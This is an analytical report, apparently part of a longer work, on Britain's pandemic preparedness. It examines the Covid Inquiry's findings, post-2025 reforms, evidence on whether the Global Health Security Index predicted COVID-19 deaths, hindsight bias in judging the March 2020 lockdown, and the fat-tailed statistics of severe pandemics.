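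### The case for the planners

Experts across the western world had advised that influenza was the greatest pandemic threat, and Hallett agrees that it was and still is. Officials also intended the plan to be useful beyond influenza. The 2011 strategy described its measures as adaptable to diseases such as SARS, and people in the system used the slogan "ready for flu, ready for anything".

Some of the preparation for influenza carried over to COVID-19. By January 2020 officials had completed a draft emergency bill and some of the planning for large numbers of deaths. Wormald said that Britain never ran out of protective equipment nationally, though he accepted that some places ran short and that staff there had to use the wrong kind. The strategy had also allowed for deaths on this scale. COVID-19 deaths took almost three years to reach the low end of the strategy's range for deaths in 15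 weeks, but lockdowns and vaccines held the toll down, so the comparison makes the planners look better than they should.

Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer during the pandemic, only "half" agreed with the criticism of the doctrine. He believed Britain had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but also that it needed a practical plan for when everything else failed. An unmitigated worst case is useful for making that plan. It becomes dangerous when it is the only case planners consider, because they start to treat the deaths as unavoidable.

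The defence is weakest on testing, tracing and quarantine. Hammond said the system identified general capabilities that officials could quickly adapt to events. But Britain had no way to test, trace or isolate large numbers of people, so officials had little to adapt. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the Inquiry that influenza had "proved an imperfect model for Covid-19".

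Whether Britain should have paid for that capacity depends on how likely it was to be needed. Hallett writes that the investment would "plainly have been worthwhile", given the devastation that followed, but as stated that argument is outcome bias. She also agrees with the Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the risk assessment in 2021, that likelihood should count for less when officials set priorities. That makes sense where nobody can estimate the likelihood well, but taken too far it leads back to maximin and gives officials no way to choose among many possible disasters.

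There is a better argument for her conclusion. COVID-19 will cost the British government more than £376 billion. If a pandemic that costly has a 1 percent chance of starting in any year, the expected cost is about £3.8 billion a year. A testing and tracing system that cut this by a tenth would be worth about £380 million a year, not counting the lives saved. The tenth is invented for illustration, and nobody in 2019 knew how much the pandemic would cost. Still, a modest permanent system looks worth paying for even if such a pandemic is fairly unlikely.

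### What has changed since

Hallett's third recommendation is that the British governments stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios, assess a range of scenarios for each risk, and correct the other four faults. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* contains the full text.

In its response, the UK Government (2025) said it broadly agreed with her recommendations. It now updates the classified assessment several times a year and has written plans for individual catastrophes, with trigger points that indicate when a risk might be escalating. It refused to abolish the system in which one department leads on each risk, but gave the Cabinet Office a larger role. The Cabinet Office's July 2025 progress report, *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), lists the recommendation on simpler committees as closed, but not the one on risk assessment.

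That autumn the government held Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history. On three days in September and October, participants worked through the emergence, containment and mitigation of a pandemic, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament (2025). The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* explains that the imaginary virus was an enterovirus, one of a group that usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Unlike Cygnus, Pegasus was not about influenza, and it began early enough in the imaginary outbreak for participants to try to stop the virus.

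Early results showed that people, especially in local services, were unsure who would take which decisions. In January 2026, a minister said that a fourth phase, on recovery, would follow in the summer and the full report in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Hallett had asked for such reports within three months of an exercise. Even if the three months are counted from the end of the recovery phase, the local services that took part in 2025 will have waited more than a year for the full findings.

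The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* replaced the 2011 strategy in March 2026. It covers five routes of transmission, including air, contaminated food or water, and insects. The UK Government (2026) has set aside about £1 billion for health protection over the current spending period, and the strategy's actions for England run to 2030. The government describes the strategy as a way to rebuild readiness, not as a response plan. The health department had drafted a response plan for respiratory diseases and intended to adapt it to the other four routes during 2026.

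The way officials choose scenarios has changed less. The government published a new National Risk Register in 2026, and the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) describes the method behind it. Panels of experts with independent chairs now review each risk, which is an improvement. But the register and the classified assessment still set out a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. Planning for five routes of transmission makes it less likely that a new disease will be one officials haven't planned for, as COVID-19 was, but it does not by itself give planners the range of scenarios, from mild to catastrophic, that Hallett asked for.

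Britain also remains weak at planning for linked risks. In November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) called the country "underprepared" and found that most plans still dealt with one emergency at a time. The committee also quoted the head of MI5, the domestic security service, as saying that AI is "supercharging" risks including the development of biological weapons.

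Officials now estimate how likely each risk is over the next two to five years. In 2023, when the published figures covered only two years, the astronomer Lord Rees told the House of Lords that this was too short for threats that grow every year, such as engineered pandemics. Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) records his proposal to plan perhaps 20 years ahead. Since July 2025 the government has published a separate analysis of slower, long-term risks. But laboratories and vaccine factories can take more than five years to build, so a threat that looks small over the register's two to five years may need money now.

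## The 2019 preparedness ranking and what happened next

About three months before COVID-19 reached Britain, an international ranking placed the United States first and Britain second out of 195 countries for their capacity to deal with an epidemic. Both then lost a larger share of their population than the average industrialised country. Researchers still disagree about whether the ranking was wrong or its critics compared it with the wrong numbers.

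### How the Index works

The ranking was the first Global Health Security Index. Two American organisations made it: the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works on nuclear and biological dangers, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) announced the results on 24 October.

For the *Global Health Security Index*, Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues (2019) wrote 140 questions in six categories, with advice from 21 experts in 13 countries. The categories were preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding rapidly, treating the sick, keeping international commitments, and the "risk environment", meaning political, social and economic conditions that could make an outbreak worse. Analysts at the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, collected the data. Each country received a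 score from 0 to 100 in every category, and its overall score was a weighted average of the six.

The analysts used only public information, because the Index's makers believe countries are safer when they can see one another's weaknesses. Countries therefore got no credit for secret plans, but could earn points for published plans that nobody had practised. The analysts also invited all 195 governments to review their own data, but only 16 responded, not including the United States or Britain.

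The average score was 40.2, and Cameron and colleagues concluded that no country was fully prepared. They still put the United States (83.5) and Britain (77.9) in their top tier, and ranked Britain first for rapid response.

*Lessons learned and lessons missed*, a study of 40 industrialised countries, estimates that between February 2020 and February 2021 there were 623,100 excess deaths in the United States (roughly 190 per 100,000 people) and 102,100 in England and Wales (roughly 170 per 100,000). The rate across all 40 countries was 141 per 100,000, or about 118 excluding the United States. Several countries far down the ranking did much better. According to *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries*, the four lower-ranked countries in the table had fewer deaths than normal over 2020 and 2021.

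| Country | Overall rank in 2019 | Score | Rank for rapid response | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 83.5 | 2 | About 190 per 100,000 in the first year |
| Britain | 2 | 77.9 | 1 | About 170 per 100,000 in the first year (England and Wales) |
| Japan | 21 | 59.8 | 31 | Below zero over two years |
| New Zealand | 35 | 54.0 | 21 | Below zero over two years |
| Mongolia | 46 | 49.5 | 90 | Below zero over two years |
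| Iceland | 58 | 46.3 | 66 | Below zero over two years |

Other countries with low scores did terribly, so the examples above don't show that the Index had the order backwards. Bulgaria, three places below Iceland with almost the same score, had the highest excess death rate in the world over those two years, at 521 per 100,000. Researchers had to compare many countries at once to learn whether the scores predicted outcomes.

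### The first tests

Most of the early comparisons used the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to +1. If preparedness saved lives, countries with higher scores should have had lower death rates, giving a negative r. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, instead found an r of +0.31 between index scores and deaths per million in the first months of the pandemic. They also tested the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary WHO assessment in which outside experts review a country's capacities, and found +0.37. Countries with higher scores didn't detect their first case sooner either. The two measures agreed closely (r = 0.82), so they had probably captured the same thing.

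*Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) reports that most published attempts to check the Index also found that it had failed its first real test.

The result depended partly on when researchers looked. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, tracked the correlation between score and death rate across the larger European Union countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic it was +0.52, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates. For the same countries and scores, the correlation had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that higher scores went with lower death rates.

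### Trust and the 177 countries

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues made a more careful test in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Lancet, 2022). They used estimates of infections and deaths in 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021, produced by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle. They studied the share of people infected separately from the share of infected people who died.

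Researchers first estimated what each country's infection and fatality rates would have been if countries had not differed in conditions that governments mostly can't control. For infections, these conditions included the seasons, altitude, population density and national income. For fatality, they included age, body weight and air pollution. The researchers then checked whether the remaining differences between countries correlated with any of 28 factors, including preparedness scores, hospital beds, corruption and trust.

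Neither the Index nor the Joint External Evaluation was meaningfully linked to either outcome. Countries where more people trusted the government, or agreed that "most people can be trusted", had fewer infections. Bollyky and colleagues estimated that the world would have had 12.9 percent fewer infections if every country had reached at least Denmark's level of trust in government, and 40.3 percent fewer if every country had reached at least Denmark's level of trust in other people.

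Those percentages assume that trust caused the difference, which the study could not show. A causal effect is plausible because people may be more willing to keep their distance or get vaccinated if they expect others to do so, and vaccination rates were higher in more trusting countries. But trust between people was also low where inequality and corruption were high, so these may explain part of the apparent effect of trust. Trust was a better guide than the preparedness scores but still not a good one, since it had no clear link with the share of infected people who died, and about 61 percent of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

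### How adjusting the deaths changes the answer

In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) reached a result more favourable to the index across 183 countries. They argued that well-prepared countries had looked worse in earlier studies because they counted their deaths properly and had old populations.

They first replaced reported deaths with IHME's estimates of excess deaths. Countries that score badly on the Index also tend to miss most of their COVID-19 deaths, which makes them look successful. With excess deaths, the correlation between score and death rate was +0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero.

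The second step was to allow for age. COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people, and countries with high scores tend to have more of them. For each country, Ledesma and colleagues calculated how many people would have died if every age group had died at the American rate. They then divided the country's excess deaths by this expected number:

comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over age groups of (American COVID-19 death rate × number of people in the country)

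A ratio above 1 means that a country did worse than the United States would have with the same population. Using this ratio can reverse a comparison between two countries. Suppose each has a million people, with 20 percent over 65 in the first and 5 percent in the second, and the American death rate is 1 per 1,000 for people under 65 and 12 per 1,000 for those over 65.

| | Older country, high score | Younger country, low score |
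|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 2,200 | 200 |
| Excess deaths | 2,400 | 1,860 |
| Expected deaths at American rates | 3,200 | 1,550 |
| Comparative mortality ratio | 0.75 | 1.20 |

The older country appears to have done eleven times worse on reported deaths and slightly worse on excess deaths, but better after adjusting for its population's age. Across the real countries, adjusting for age moved the correlation from +0.11 to −0.39.

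The third step was to adjust for income, because rich countries can afford both better preparation and better care. The link weakened but remained, with each additional 5 points on the Index associated with a ratio 0.21 lower (the world average was 1.79). A later study, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found a similar shift in death rates 300 days after each country's first case. In that study, correcting for missing data made more difference than correcting for age.

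### How far the better result holds

The adjustments are sensible, and they refute the idea that preparation made things worse. The evidence that it helped is weaker, because the link disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used excess-death estimates from WHO or the Economist instead of IHME's. In countries scoring below 40, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times as high as WHO's. These are mostly countries with poor death records, so all three groups rely on models. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two rely too heavily on reported deaths. They may be right, but the case for the Index then depends on which model is most accurate where death records are poor.

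Using American death rates may also make the Index look better than it is. Some evidence suggests that COVID-19 deaths in poorer countries were less concentrated among older people. If so, expected death tolls based on American rates are too low for young, poor countries, which makes their ratios look worse than they should.

The overall score's link with lower mortality is also statistically borderline. Because Ledesma and colleagues tested 57 measures, they set a strict cut-off of 0.0009 for the p-value, the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if none existed. After the income adjustment, the overall score has a p-value of 0.0015, which misses the cut-off. That cut-off is harsh for the measure they most wanted to test, but one of the six categories, the risk environment, does meet it. This category, which covers things like effective government and inequality rather than laboratories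 or emergency plans, is also the only one that kept its link with lower mortality when they used the other estimates of deaths.

Three of the paper's eight authors worked at NTI, and two had led the 2019 Index. The paper reports its own unfavourable results, so these ties are no reason to dismiss it. The GHS Index website presents the finding more strongly than the paper does, as true of the "vast majority" of well-prepared countries. A correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation between countries.

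Bollyky's team had also used IHME's figures and adjusted for age, so those corrections alone can't explain why the two studies disagree. They may disagree because deaths per person equal infections per person multiplied by the share of infected people who die. A score weakly linked to both factors might show no clear link when researchers test each one separately, as Bollyky's team did, but still show a link with deaths per person.

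Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided the dispute over models by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when they analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately, the link weakened and in most years was no longer statistically significant. The advanced economies averaged 58 points and the emerging ones 47, so the overall comparison was largely between richer and poorer countries. The sample leaves out most of the poorest countries, where preparation might matter more. Still, the Index seems to be a rough measure of a state's general capability and a poor way to compare similar countries, which is what people use a ranking for.

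### Having a capacity and using it

Ledesma and colleagues call the Index an inventory of resources and plans, not a forecast of how a country will behave in a crisis. The United States had the highest score in the edition they used, but its mortality ratio was only the 41st lowest among 57 high-income countries. They blame differences in the measures states adopted, confusing messages to the public, and early rules that delayed testing even though the country had plenty of laboratories.

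The way the Index combines its categories hides this problem. In an average, excellent laboratories can make up for bad government. In an emergency the two are closer to being multiplied. A country with 80 points of capacity that uses half of it has 40 points working for it, while one with 55 points that uses nine-tenths has almost 50. (The same gap separates an AI model's score on a biology test from what a person could do with its help.)

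The Index included some questions about whether countries tested their capacity, because capacity on paper might not work in practice. It found that fewer than 5 percent of countries required a yearly test of their emergency operations centre. Exercises alone are not enough either, since Britain held them but did not act on many of the lessons.

### One pandemic is a small sample

All 183 countries in the study faced the same virus, so the findings may not hold for other diseases. If COVID-19 had mainly killed young adults, as the 1918 influenza did, countries with young populations would have lost one of their main advantages. Trust might also matter less against a disease that spreads through food or insects, where governments depend less on people keeping apart. Researchers would need data from different outbreaks, rather than from more countries, to test this, and severe pandemics are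 rare.

COVID-19 also tested only part of what the Index measures, so a low death toll from it is no evidence that a country is ready for an engineered pathogen. These studies compare deaths, so they can't count outbreaks that a country stopped at the source. They also don't show whether the Index's biosecurity questions, which cover keeping dangerous pathogens from people who would misuse them, identify the countries most at risk. In 2019, 81 percent of countries scored in the lowest tier on biosecurity, and none legally required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

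Bollyky and colleagues point out that the Index and the Joint External Evaluation were designed to find gaps, not to predict pandemic deaths. That is a fair defence, but there is little reason to spend money on raising a score if no outcome could count against it. It would be better to test scores against how countries handle smaller, more frequent events, such as how quickly they detect an ordinary outbreak or expand testing. After COVID-19, researchers chose which deaths to count, over what period and with what adjustments when the death tolls were already known. They could agree on these choices before the next pandemic.

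### Later editions

The second global edition of the Index, published in 2021, has 37 indicators instead of 34. It includes questions on trust in medical advice and on planning for measures such as distancing. The highest score was 75.9, down from 83.5 in 2019, but the changes to the questions make the two hard to compare. WHO also revised the Joint External Evaluation, issuing a third edition in 2022.

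The 2021 edition is still the latest to cover the whole world. In July 2026 the same project released an index for Africa, with new indicators and guidance from African experts. GHS Index's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026) reports that the average African score rose from 32.4 in 2021 to 41.5. GHS Index's *The Africa Health Security Index* (2026) reports that scores improved in 52 of 54 countries, but that biosecurity remained critically low and a gap persisted between countries' capacity to develop vaccines and treatments and their capacity to deploy them.

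Two months earlier the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent group that tracks readiness for health crises, had concluded that the world was no safer from pandemics after a decade of investment. In *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), the board says that outbreaks are becoming more frequent and more damaging. A country can build more laboratories and still fall behind if the danger grows faster.

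## The decisions of March 2020 judged afterwards

In 2019 an international ranking placed Britain first in the world for responding rapidly to an epidemic. On 23 March 2020, two months after scientists first met to advise the government on the new coronavirus, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, ordered the country to stay at home. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in November 2025 that the lockdown came a week too late, and that earlier, milder restrictions might have made it unnecessary. Some critics of the Inquiry think Britain should not have locked down at all. People judging the decision now know how fast the virus was spreading, how the public behaved and how soon a vaccine came, none of which ministers knew in March 2020.

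### From the first meeting to the lockdown

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) gives ministers a consensus view from scientists, and COBR is the government's committee for handling crises. SAGE first met about the virus on 22 January, according to Hallett's *Core decision-making and political governance* (2025). Most of the other details below come from her executive summary, which East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reproduces.

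| Date in 2020 | What officials knew or believed | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | Britain had its first cases. Nobody was sure whether people without symptoms could spread the virus. | SAGE began to meet. |
| February | In the reasonable worst case, up to 80 percent of people would catch the virus. Testing and tracing could not cope with a pandemic. | Neither COBR nor the Cabinet met during the mid-February school holiday. |
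| 3 March | There were 39 confirmed cases. | It published a plan to contain the virus, then delay it. |
| 13 March | There might be thousands of new cases a day, enough to overwhelm hospitals even with social distancing. | It asked people with symptoms to stay at home for seven days. |
| 16 March | Slowing the virus would not be enough. | It advised household quarantine and social distancing. |
| 20 March | Cases were still rising fast. | It closed schools, pubs and restaurants. |
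| 23 March | Cases were doubling every three to four days, and London's intensive care units would be full within ten days. Almost 300 people had died. | It ordered a lockdown. |

Officials knew that 39 was an undercount because Britain was testing so few people. On 2 March, the day before ministers published their plan, the government's panel of epidemic modellers had warned that the virus was probably already spreading steadily in the country (SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020)). So containment, the plan's first stage, was probably out of date when the plan was published.

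Deaths also allowed a rough estimate of how many people had been infected. Britain announced its first death on 5 March. Modellers at Imperial College London had suggested in February that about 1 percent of infected people died, and death came roughly three weeks after infection. One death therefore implied about 100 infections in mid-February. If those doubled every five days, there would have been about 1,800 by 5 March, when Britain had confirmed little more than 100 cases. One death is weak evidence, and the true number could easily have been several times higher or lower, but the calculation shows that the official count was a poor guide to the number of infections.

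The government had also taken from its influenza strategy the belief that it could slow a pandemic but not stop one. It expected most people to catch the virus eventually and the population to become immune as a result. Hallett found that ministers regarded a large wave as inevitable but were not trying to spread the infection, despite some people's suspicions at the time. SAGE advised them to delay restrictions until nearer the peak, partly to limit the social and economic harm.

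The other reason for waiting was that people might tire of restrictions and stop obeying them when they mattered most. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, and Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, both worried about this. The idea became known as "behavioural fatigue", and Hallett found that it had no basis in behavioural science. The government's panel of behavioural scientists could have told it so, but several other teams in Whitehall were also advising on behaviour, and it was unclear who was accountable for the idea. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling panel, told the Inquiry that links between the modellers and the behavioural scientists were "non-existent initially".

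### What Report 9 modelled

On 16 March the Imperial team published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually called Report 9. The team adapted a simulation model it had built for influenza. The model assigns each simulated person a household and, where appropriate, a school or workplace, using census and other data. The virus spreads between people who meet in these places or in the wider community, and about a third of infections occur at home.

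They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others on average, and that 0.9 percent of infected people would die. The assumed risk of death ranged from 0.002 percent for children under ten to 9.3 percent for people of 80 and over. About 4.4 percent of infected people would need a hospital bed, and 30 percent of those would need critical care. They then simulated the epidemic under different combinations of restrictions.

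| Response in the model | Deaths in Great Britain | Peak demand for critical care beds |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions, and nobody changes their behaviour | 510,000 | Over 30 times capacity |
| Three months of isolating the sick and quarantining their households, with distancing for people over 70 | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
| Isolation and household quarantine, with distancing for everyone when cases are high | 85,000 to 98,000 over two years | About twice capacity |
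| The same, with schools and universities also closed when cases are high | 8,700 to 39,000 over two years | Within capacity |

A rough calculation comes close to the figure of 510,000 deaths. In the simulation, 81 percent of about 65 million people catch the virus and 0.9 percent of those infected die, which gives a little under half a million deaths. Ferguson and colleagues did not count the people who would die because hospitals were full, so in that respect the figure is too low.

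The figure of 510,000 deaths was a conditional projection, an estimate of what would happen if certain things were true, rather than a forecast of what will happen. Ferguson and colleagues called the condition behind it "unlikely", because people would probably protect themselves even if the government did nothing. The figure was also uncertain. Their range for the fatality rate was 0.4 to 1.4 percent, which by simple proportion gives about 230,000 to 790,000 deaths.

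The second row of the table mattered more to the decision than the first, because it was close to what the government had been planning and was projected to lead to a quarter of a million deaths even if every patient got a bed. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that the only viable strategy was suppression, reducing the average number of people each case infects to below one so that the epidemic shrinks. They warned that restrictions might have to last until a vaccine arrived, perhaps 18 months or more, and that infections would rebound if restrictions ended too soon. They did not try to weigh the economic and social harm of these measures.

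They also explained why the conclusion had come so late. Earlier planning had assumed half as much demand for intensive care, and the National Health Service had only just become clear about how many beds it could provide. But the new estimate of demand was eight times capacity, so the earlier one was already four times capacity. Officials could have discovered several weeks earlier that the plan would overwhelm hospitals if someone had compared the earlier estimate with the number of beds.

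### The Inquiry's verdict and the 23,000 deaths

In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett sums up the response of Britain's four governments as "too little, too late". She calls February "a lost month". In her view, the governments had no choice by 23 March but to lock down, and only because of their own earlier failures. If they had issued the advice of 16 March sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter, or "conceivably" unnecessary.

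The most widely reported finding, in Hallett's executive summary, was that modelling "has established" that a lockdown on or just after 16 March would have cut deaths in England before 1 July by 48 percent, or about 23,000. The percentage came from evidence by Neil Ferguson, who led Report 9, and from a paper by Edward Knock and colleagues, also at Imperial. They had fitted a model to English data on deaths, hospital patients and infections, then rerun the first wave with the restrictions starting a week earlier. In the rerun, 25,600 people died instead of an estimated 48,600. The uncertainty interval for the lower figure ran from 15,900 to 38,400, so the number of deaths avoided could have been anywhere from about 10,000 to more than 30,000.

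In February 2026 Ed Humpherson, director general of Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation, objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that the word "established" overstated the certainty of the result. Ferguson had also confirmed to the regulator that the rerun brought forward both the lockdown and the voluntary social distancing of 16 March. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate for a Britain that began social distancing on 9 March and locked down on 16 March.

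In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive and pointed out that the report's main text was more careful. On what the rerun had changed, he replied that the paper had not made this clear and that the confirmation "does not change the position". This is a weak answer, because the number is for a different policy from the one in Hallett's summary, although the conclusion that Britain acted too late may well still hold. The rerun also did not test her more interesting suggestion, that earlier voluntary measures could have avoided a lockdown. Knock and colleagues found that only the lockdown consistently brought the number of people each case infected below one, which counts somewhat against that suggestion.

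Opponents of lockdown went further. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports the objections of two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson. They argue, fairly, that nobody can test the model's assumptions about how people would have reacted to earlier restrictions, and that it does not separate the effect of the law from that of voluntary caution. They also say that the modelling was never a peer-reviewed study, which is wrong, since Knock and colleagues published theirs in *Science Translational Medicine* in 2021. Another opponent complained in UnHerd (2025) that the Inquiry had refused even to consider peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduce deaths.

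The strongest part of the opponents' case is that many people had voluntarily cut down on travel and social contact before 23 March, as data published later showed. If infections were already about to fall, the legal order saved fewer lives than the model implies. Ministers had a different impression at the time, perhaps because crowds are easier to notice than people staying at home. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* quotes a private letter to Johnson from the evening before the lockdown, which warned that Londoners were ignoring the advice and that shopping areas had been busy all weekend.

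However, a simple calculation suggests that the 48 percent is not excessive. If infections double every three and a half days, they quadruple in a week, and the same restrictions a week earlier would have prevented about three-quarters of the deaths. But the figure only covers deaths up to 1 July. Fewer infections in the spring would have left more people without immunity in the autumn, and some of the 23,000 might have died then instead. Ferguson and colleagues had predicted in Report 9 that, without a vaccine, the better a country suppressed its first wave, the larger its next one would be.

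### Experiments on judging after the event

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested hindsight bias by asking people to read a short account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The account left out how the war ended, and readers estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group knew only what was in the account. Fischhoff told each of four other groups that a different outcome was the true one, and asked them to judge from the same information how likely that outcome had been.

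Readers who were not told the result gave a British victory about a 34 percent chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. Being told that the Gurkhas had won raised the probability given to a Gurkha victory from 21 to 38 percent, so the effect did not depend on the outcome being true. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they had not been told the outcome, or as other readers who had not been told would answer. They still gave inflated probabilities.

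In one case from their 1988 study of outcome bias, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a doctor who decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with heart trouble. The operation should extend his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. In some versions the man recovers, and in others he dies. A 92 percent chance of 15 more years averages 13.8 years, compared with 10 without surgery, so the decision looks sound whether he lives or dies.

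In five studies by Baron and Hershey, students rated the thinking behind such decisions as better, or the decision-maker as more competent, when things turned out well, even though they knew they had all the information the decision-maker had. When asked, the students said that outcomes should not affect their ratings, although they had.

These experiments bear on the Inquiry's evidence. Hallett accepted "the consensus of the evidence" that lockdown should have come a week earlier. One of her witnesses writes in allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided* that a week was the majority view, while Matt Hancock, the health secretary, thought it should have been three. That would have been 2 March, the day before his government published a plan to contain the virus. All these witnesses knew how the first wave had ended, so their agreement is much weaker evidence of what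 was obvious in March than documents from March would be.

Hindsight can also distort the record. According to Hallett's summary, thousands of cases had been identified outside China by the end of January, but WHO's daily report for 31 January listed 106 outside China and nearly 10,000 inside it. Whatever its cause, the mistake makes the warning signs of January look clearer than they were.

### Which errors were visible at the time

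Several of the Inquiry's criticisms hardly depend on hindsight. By February ministers had an official worst case in which four-fifths of the population caught the virus, and they knew that testing and tracing could not cope. They could have started planning for this worst case without thinking it likely. Yet nobody worked out how a lockdown would operate, what it would do to schoolchildren or how it would end. COBR broke for a holiday, and Johnson did not chair it until 2 March. Hallett attributes this partly to optimism and partly to scepticism after earlier disease scares. The scepticism is some evidence that false alarms make governments slower.

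Another error was the belief that people would soon tire of restrictions, which officials could have caught by asking what evidence supported it. They could also have questioned the assumption that nobody can stop a respiratory pandemic. Ferguson and colleagues cited China and South Korea as places that had suppressed the virus, at least temporarily.

Other things became clear only later. Report 9 assumed that infections had been doubling every five days, and the estimate of three to four days came a week later. Nobody knew how many infected people had no symptoms, although officials could have allowed for symptomless infection, and nobody knew when there would be a vaccine. Ferguson and colleagues expected one to take at least 12 to 18 months and thought it might not work well, but Britain began vaccinating in December 2020. Delaying infections saves many more lives if a good vaccine is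 nine months away than if it never comes, so part of the case for an early lockdown rests on the luck of getting a good vaccine that soon.

The week between 16 and 23 March is the hardest to judge. Ferguson and colleagues thought that critical care beds might run out in the second week of April, and that any restriction would take two to three weeks to affect hospital numbers. On those estimates, ministers had just enough time to try voluntary measures and see whether they worked. But infections were doubling every three to four days, which left too little time for that. By 23 March, London was ten days from running out of critical care beds, and it would have taken two to three weeks to see whether the measures were working.

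There was still a good argument on 16 March for not waiting, and it doesn't depend on hindsight. Infections rise much faster in an uncontrolled epidemic than they fall in a lockdown. Suppose they double every three and a half days before a lockdown and halve every two weeks during it (the second number is only for illustration). A week's delay then quadruples infections, and bringing them back down takes four more weeks of lockdown. A minister who thought a lockdown was probable, even one who cared only about keeping it short, therefore had reason to start early. But this argument depends on expecting a lockdown, and the government had begun to consider one only a few days before.

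Hallett is harshest about the autumn, when England, Wales and Northern Ireland again imposed restrictions too late, a repetition she calls "inexcusable". Hindsight bias is much less of a worry here, because by September everyone had seen the first wave, and scientists had been predicting a second since early in the pandemic.

### The preparedness paradox

When prevention succeeds, the disaster does not happen, and the danger looks exaggerated. This is called the preparedness paradox. If the lockdown had come earlier and worked better, more people might now believe that it was unnecessary. Report 9 is an obvious target for this kind of doubt. It projected 510,000 deaths for a country that did nothing. The roughly 48,600 deaths in England's first wave do not refute that projection, because England locked down.

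The paradox is a risky argument, though, because anyone who raises a false alarm can use it too. Little happens whether a disaster was prevented or was never coming, so people need evidence other than the final death toll to tell the two apart.

One way to judge Report 9 is to check its assumptions separately. It assumed that about 0.9 percent of infected people would die, and Knock and colleagues estimated that about 1.0 percent did in England's first wave, so the virus was as dangerous as the report assumed. At that rate, 48,600 deaths mean that nearly five million people had caught the virus, less than a tenth of England's population. If 81 percent had caught it, as in the report's simulation, about 450,000 would have died in England alone. Fewer might have caught it even without orders to stay at home, because frightened people stay at home anyway, but nobody knows how much difference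 that would have made over a whole year.

Britain had lost some 211,000 people by January 2023, despite several lockdowns and, from December 2020, vaccines, so voluntary caution alone would probably not have kept deaths lower. That toll is far higher than in any of Report 9's suppression scenarios, though those covered only two years.

The danger can also be judged by what happened when restrictions ended, since nothing should have changed if it was imaginary. England lifted most of its restrictions on 4 July 2020 and was back in lockdown on 5 November. In Northern Ireland that autumn, restrictions lapsed for a week between two longer periods, and Hallett links the gap to a 25 percent rise in cases. A single week in one small place proves little, since cases were rising across much of Britain, but many such episodes together would be hard to explain if restrictions did nothing.

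The order of events can also show that a measure did not end an outbreak. Swine flu had disappeared from Fort Dix months before vaccinations began in 1976, so the vaccine could not have stopped it there.

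## Three calculations of the odds of a severe pandemic

The 3 percent annual chance of an influenza pandemic that British officials gave Matt Hancock in 2018 covered both mild and severe pandemics. Planners also need to know how quickly the chance falls as the death toll rises. Three groups of researchers have tried to work this out, one using 72 epidemics over nearly 2,500 years, another using 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, and the third simulating 100,000 possible years. They agree that a few enormous pandemics cause most of the expected deaths. Only two estimate how often such pandemics occur, and their published figures differ by a factor of about three.

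### How a fat tail works

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, use the standard mathematical definition. A tail is fat if, for large events, the chance of exceeding a size x shrinks as a power of x:

P(X > x) ∝ x^(−α)

Here X is the size of an event, such as the number of people an epidemic kills, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The number α sets how quickly events become rarer as their size increases, and a smaller α means a fatter tail.

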